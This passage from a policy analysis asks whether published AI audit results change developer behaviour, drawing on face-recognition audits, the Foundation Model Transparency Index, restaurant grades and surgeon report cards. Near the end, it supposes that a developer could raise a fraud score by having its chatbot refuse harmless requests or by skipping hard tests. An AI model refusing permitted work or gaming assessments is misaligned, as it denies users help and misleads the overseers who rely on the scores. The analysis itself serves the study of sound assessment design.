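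The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president defended when the Accord was signed (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Neither position is an objection to publication itself. Meta's is partly about which duties the law had created, and an administration that prefers cooperation could still ask companies to publish their auditors' main findings.

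Security is a more direct objection, but every rule here that covers exploit details already allows companies to redact them. Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a developer's reputation, if worrying behaviour became public, among the risks of giving outsiders more access. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because much of the pressure a published finding puts on a developer comes from the risk to its reputation.

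A more serious problem is that a duty to publish can discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments that a developer's own framework calls for, so a developer that plans fewer tests has fewer bad results to report. Employers in New York City could avoid publishing a bad ratio by deciding that their tool was out of scope. Companies would lose most of that temptation if the outside assessment were compulsory and someone else decided whom it covered, as is the case under the DSA.

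An audit like the DSA's would cost more, and its annual timetable would be too slow for AI. But the DSA's treatment of redactions would need only a small change. Platforms already send regulators their reasons for every redaction. California's rule would require them to publish those reasons too, except where doing so would reveal what was redacted.

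## Whether publishing results changes what developers do

Calder changed Wren's fraud filter on 9 November, before the public knew about the trick that defeated it. Northgate's private report may have been enough to prompt the change, or Calder may have wanted the summary to mention a fix. To tell these explanations apart, a study needs a comparison group, such as similar companies not named publicly or companies that received the same results privately.

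### Five routes from a summary to a decision

A published result can put pressure on a developer through at least five groups of people, and each route should leave different evidence.

| Route | How it might work on Calder | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Executives want no more headlines about the 59 failures | Named companies improve faster than equally bad ones that nobody named, even if no customers leave |
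| Buyers | The bank makes a retest a condition of its contract | Sales move towards products with better scores after publication |
| Insurers | An insurer charges more to cover a chatbot that scored a 2 | Premiums vary with scores, and developers fix problems before renewal |
| Regulators | An official asks about the 39 late complaints | Inquiries cite the finding, and conduct changes after they begin |
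| Staff | A safety engineer uses the score to argue for a bigger team | Interviews or internal records; more change where the result was news to the staff |

Most of the evidence is indirect because researchers rarely get to see inside a company. An exception is a study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which graded 26 technology companies in 2018 on privacy and freedom of expression. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, in which Kogen read the index's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviews are good evidence of how companies handle a grade internally, but weaker evidence of how much the grade changed what they did, since companies like to appear responsive and campaigners like to appear effective.

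There is less evidence that published results influence developers through insurers than through any other route. No study seems to have linked a published AI assessment to the price of insurance.

### Face recognition after *Gender Shades*

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the best-known test of whether publishing results changes what AI developers do. It followed up on *Gender Shades*, the 2018 test of gender-guessing software. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their *Gender Shades* results privately to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, in December 2017, and the press named the three companies the following February. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

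| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

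The improvements at the named companies are very large for an eight-month period. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they released their new versions, so it clearly had some influence. Buyers probably had little effect on the improvements, because few could have switched products in that time.

The comparison with the other two companies is much weaker. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly discussed the first audit. With only five companies, the three named ones would still take the top three places one time in ten if naming made no difference and each company was equally likely to be in either group.

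Amazon released an updated product after the follow-up study named it, which strengthens the case a little. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that by then Amazon's smallest gaps between groups, like Microsoft's, were in gender classification, the task on which both companies had faced a public audit. This suggests that naming a company prompts a fix, but also that the fix may not extend beyond the audited task. NIST examined 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, most of them for matching one photograph to another, and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

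IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning and only about two weeks after the first news story, so it must have started work before publication, though it knew that publication was coming. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. An outside retest was therefore needed to find out how much had changed. Publication had fixed much of the original problem, but it also helped lead IBM to later build a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to the website Flickr without knowing that they would be used this way.

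### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, has followed AI developers for longer. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no criteria about the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company gets points for disclosing information, so a terrible safety result gets the same credit as an excellent one.

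The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on information that researchers could find publicly, and the average score was 37. For the second edition, seven months later, Bommasani and colleagues kept the same criteria but asked companies to report on themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 criteria each, which accounts for much of the rise. The request for a report may have mattered more than the embarrassment of a low score, since six of the fourteen companies had never been scored before.

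Some of the gains were also easy. Several companies earned points by stating that they had used no human labour to create their training data. Other gains may reflect information that was already public the year before but that the researchers had missed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then introduced 55 new criteria, revised 36 and kept 9 unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing a model's abilities in very general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted wrote reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. One that did not said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six of the companies that had not, and the average score fell to 41.

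Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average of these six** | **36** | **54** | **43** |
| **Average of all companies assessed** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

The 17-point fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 exaggerates how much companies' conduct changed. The nine companies assessed in both years fell by 6 points on average, from 55 to 49, partly because the criteria became stricter. Much of the remaining difference comes from a change in which companies were assessed. The five that left had averaged about 63, and the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall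 as a decline in transparency after a year of improvement, which is true of the averages.

But some of the decline was real. OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta still disclosed what type of chip it had used but no longer how many. These comparisons use the same criteria and the same companies, so changes to the rubric or sample cannot explain the differences. Wan and colleagues attribute such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, in which rivals can use what a company reveals. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a legal reason not to disclose their training data.

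IBM went the other way, from 64 to 95, and disclosed details that no other company did, such as where it licensed its training data. Wan and colleagues cite IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. It is also possible that these companies wanted to be open anyway and used the Index to advertise the fact. (The Stanford centre that runs the Index has a partnership with IBM, which it discloses and says did not affect the scores.)

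All three sell mainly to businesses, as does Amazon, and the four average 68. The seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30. This fits the idea that business buyers demand more information, but all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. The other three companies that wrote their own reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average only 36, so who wrote the report doesn't explain the whole gap, though comparing four companies with three is weak evidence.

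Effort still affects the results a good deal. After seeing their first scores, companies could clarify or add to what they had disclosed, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. The grading seems fairly reliable. Two researchers scored each criterion separately and agreed on 89.4% of them, which implies a kappa of about 0.75 if both awarded points at the average rate seen before companies responded.

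Public grades haven't stopped developers from weakening their safety promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the index, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He may be right, but more companies answering a survey only shows that they are interested. Nobody knows whether the promises would have weakened faster without the grades.

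### Restaurants with a letter in the window

Economists have studied public grades for much longer in other industries, where they can compare hundreds or thousands of businesses. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring many restaurants to display a hygiene grade by the door. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few customers saw the results.

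Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared cities within the county that adopted the cards at different times. They found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Compared with before the cards, revenue rose about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. For years this was the standard example of a simple grade that made people safer.

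In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the health result with more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 a month to 125 and then ends, admissions will fall by 20% whatever restaurants do. When the researchers treated other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grading at the same time, they found the same apparent effect there, although none had changed its system.

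The reanalysis removes the best evidence that the cards improved health, though it doesn't prove that they had no effect. Without that evidence, the rise in inspection scores is hard to interpret. Restaurants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become reluctant to give an 89. After grading began, scores bunched at 90 and just above, much as pollution readings in Gujarat bunched just below the legal limit. In an earlier study of ten American health departments, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so customers had almost nothing to compare.

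An AI assessor faces the same danger if a published threshold matters a great deal to a developer. To learn whether a rising score reflects safer products, researchers also need a measure that nobody graded, such as how much money customers lose to fraud.

### Surgeons and the patients they turned away

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%.

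Surgeons can also improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients, even when the figures are adjusted for how ill patients are. Suppose an average surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 80 each have a 2% risk of dying and 20 each have a 15% risk, but the adjustment formula puts the risk for those 20 at only 10%. The surgeon can expect 4.6 deaths, while the formula predicts 3.6, so the surgeon looks 28% worse than average. If the surgeon turned away those 20 patients, the expected and predicted deaths would both be 1.6, and the surgeon would look average.

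Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* They compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with patients in other states, before and after the report cards. Because hospitals can choose whom to operate on, they followed everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery. Turning patients away can't explain a drop in deaths among all heart attack patients.

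Dranove and his co-authors found that bypass surgery shifted toward healthier patients. Judged by hospital spending in the year before surgery, bypass patients became roughly 4 to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. More people had surgery overall, and hospitals spent more. But sicker patients had worse outcomes, including more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. The researchers concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

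Researchers disagree about how often surgeons avoided severely ill patients after results were published. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on such patients. But Peterson and colleagues (1998) found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had to leave the state for surgery, and the death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. Those rates covered only people who had surgery, so surgeons turning away the sickest patients could still explain part of the fall. Ghali and colleagues (1997) also found a similar decline in Massachusetts, where results were not published, which suggests that surgery was improving for other reasons.

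AI developers can also turn away hard cases. Wren could score better on fraud by refusing to help a bank train its staff to recognise scams. A developer could stop submitting a model for difficult tests, or leave a survey unanswered. An assessor can detect excessive refusals by testing harmless requests too, but detecting missing tests and survey answers requires recording who declined to take part. Dranove's design suggests a more general remedy, which is to measure everyone the product affects, including the people it stopped serving.

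### How the pressure reached the surgeons

The surgical studies also help to distinguish the ways publication can change behavior. Jha and Epstein (2006) found that patients who chose a top-rated New York hospital or surgeon had about half the risk of dying of those who chose one in the bottom quarter. Yet good ratings didn't bring in more patients, so buyers had little influence. Surgeons with the worst ratings were much more likely to retire or leave practice soon after a report came out, which suggests they were responding to pressure from colleagues or employers, or to their own pride.

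Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's surgeon report cards to compare two motives for improving. Some surgeons learned from the reports that they were doing worse than they had thought, while others stood to lose patients. Kolstad estimated that surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to profit. For AI, this suggests that a finding may have most effect if it reaches the engineers who can act on it and tells them something they didn't know, which the full report could do even if nothing were published.

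Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared three groups of hospitals in Wisconsin. The first had its safety and quality results published, the second received its results only in private, and the third received no results. The hospitals with published results started more efforts to improve, especially where they had scored badly. The researchers assigned hospitals to the second and third groups at random, but the first group consisted of hospitals in one region that already had a publishing scheme, and these may have differed from the others in other ways.

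A fully randomised trial was less encouraging. Tu and colleagues (2009) assigned 86 hospital groups in Ontario to have report cards on their heart care published either early or about a year and a half later. The early group did not improve significantly more than the late group on the trial's main measures of whether patients got the recommended care. Publication alone evidently doesn't guarantee a response, even from professionals with strong reasons to care about the result.

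### Why some grades changed only paperwork

The face recognition audit seems to have changed products more than the Transparency Index has. One reason is that a company could improve its audit score only by making fewer mistakes on the photographs, whereas it can raise its transparency score by disclosing more information. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format of the examples they had supplied. IBM did reveal new facts, but nobody could tell from its score of 95 whether its models had become safer.

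Microsoft also faced a different choice from developers asked to disclose where their training data came from. It could not opt out of a test that needed only an ordinary customer account, and it could fix the problem with better training data, which also made the product more accurate for everyone. Disclosing the sources of training data can lead to a lawsuit and help a competitor, and avoiding a low grade is unlikely to be worth those risks. Wan and colleagues observe that the large American developers cluster in the middle of their ranking, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low place but have little to gain from a high one.

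Repeated measurement by an outsider also matters. Without the second test, IBM's 3.5% would have been the public figure. The Gujarat plants that cut their pollution also faced back-checks and a regulator that could act on the results. The hygiene cards had legal force too, but nobody routinely repeated the inspections, so higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

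The cases are few and all differ in several respects, so nobody can say which of these features matters most. Northgate's fraud score is based on Wren's replies, and Northgate can retest it with new items. The cases do suggest that this score is more likely to change Calder's product than a criterion Calder can meet by publishing a policy.

### Does more detail make a difference?

No study appears to have isolated the effect of adding detail to the published summary of an AI assessment. The Transparency Index can't be used to isolate it, because its criteria, companies and methods changed together. *Gender Shades* named companies and gave separate error rates for each group of faces, but no version gave only an overall rate for comparison. IBM's engineers plausibly needed to know that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, but they had that information from the private warning,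 regardless of what newspapers printed.

The closest evidence from other fields concerns simpler summaries. The US government had published detailed quality measures for nursing homes for years before it added an overall rating of one to five stars in 2008. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) found that after the change, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. In San Francisco, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the review site Yelp to post restaurants' hygiene scores, and found that customers responded more strongly when a prominent alert marked the restaurants with the worst scores.

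Both studies are about ordinary customers, who have little time to read. They support putting a clear grade at the top of a summary, but they don't show that the details below it were useless, since the detailed measures stayed online in both cases. A bank's security team or a regulator may need the numbers that most customers skip. Detail can also affect a developer directly, because it is harder to claim a problem is fixed when readers know the trick worked in 52 of 58 attempts.

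Assessors could test whether publishing a finding makes developers more likely to fix it. They could take findings of similar severity, choose at random which to describe fully in the summary and which to include only in a count, then check six months later how many the developer had fixed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 50% to 70%, they would need about 90 findings in each group. At eight findings per summary, that would take at least 23 assessments, and probably more, because a developer that fixes one finding is likely to fix others. Northgate could not do this alone, but several assessors with a shared definition of "fixed" could. They would have to exclude any finding that customers need to know about to protect themselves, so the results would apply best to less urgent findings.
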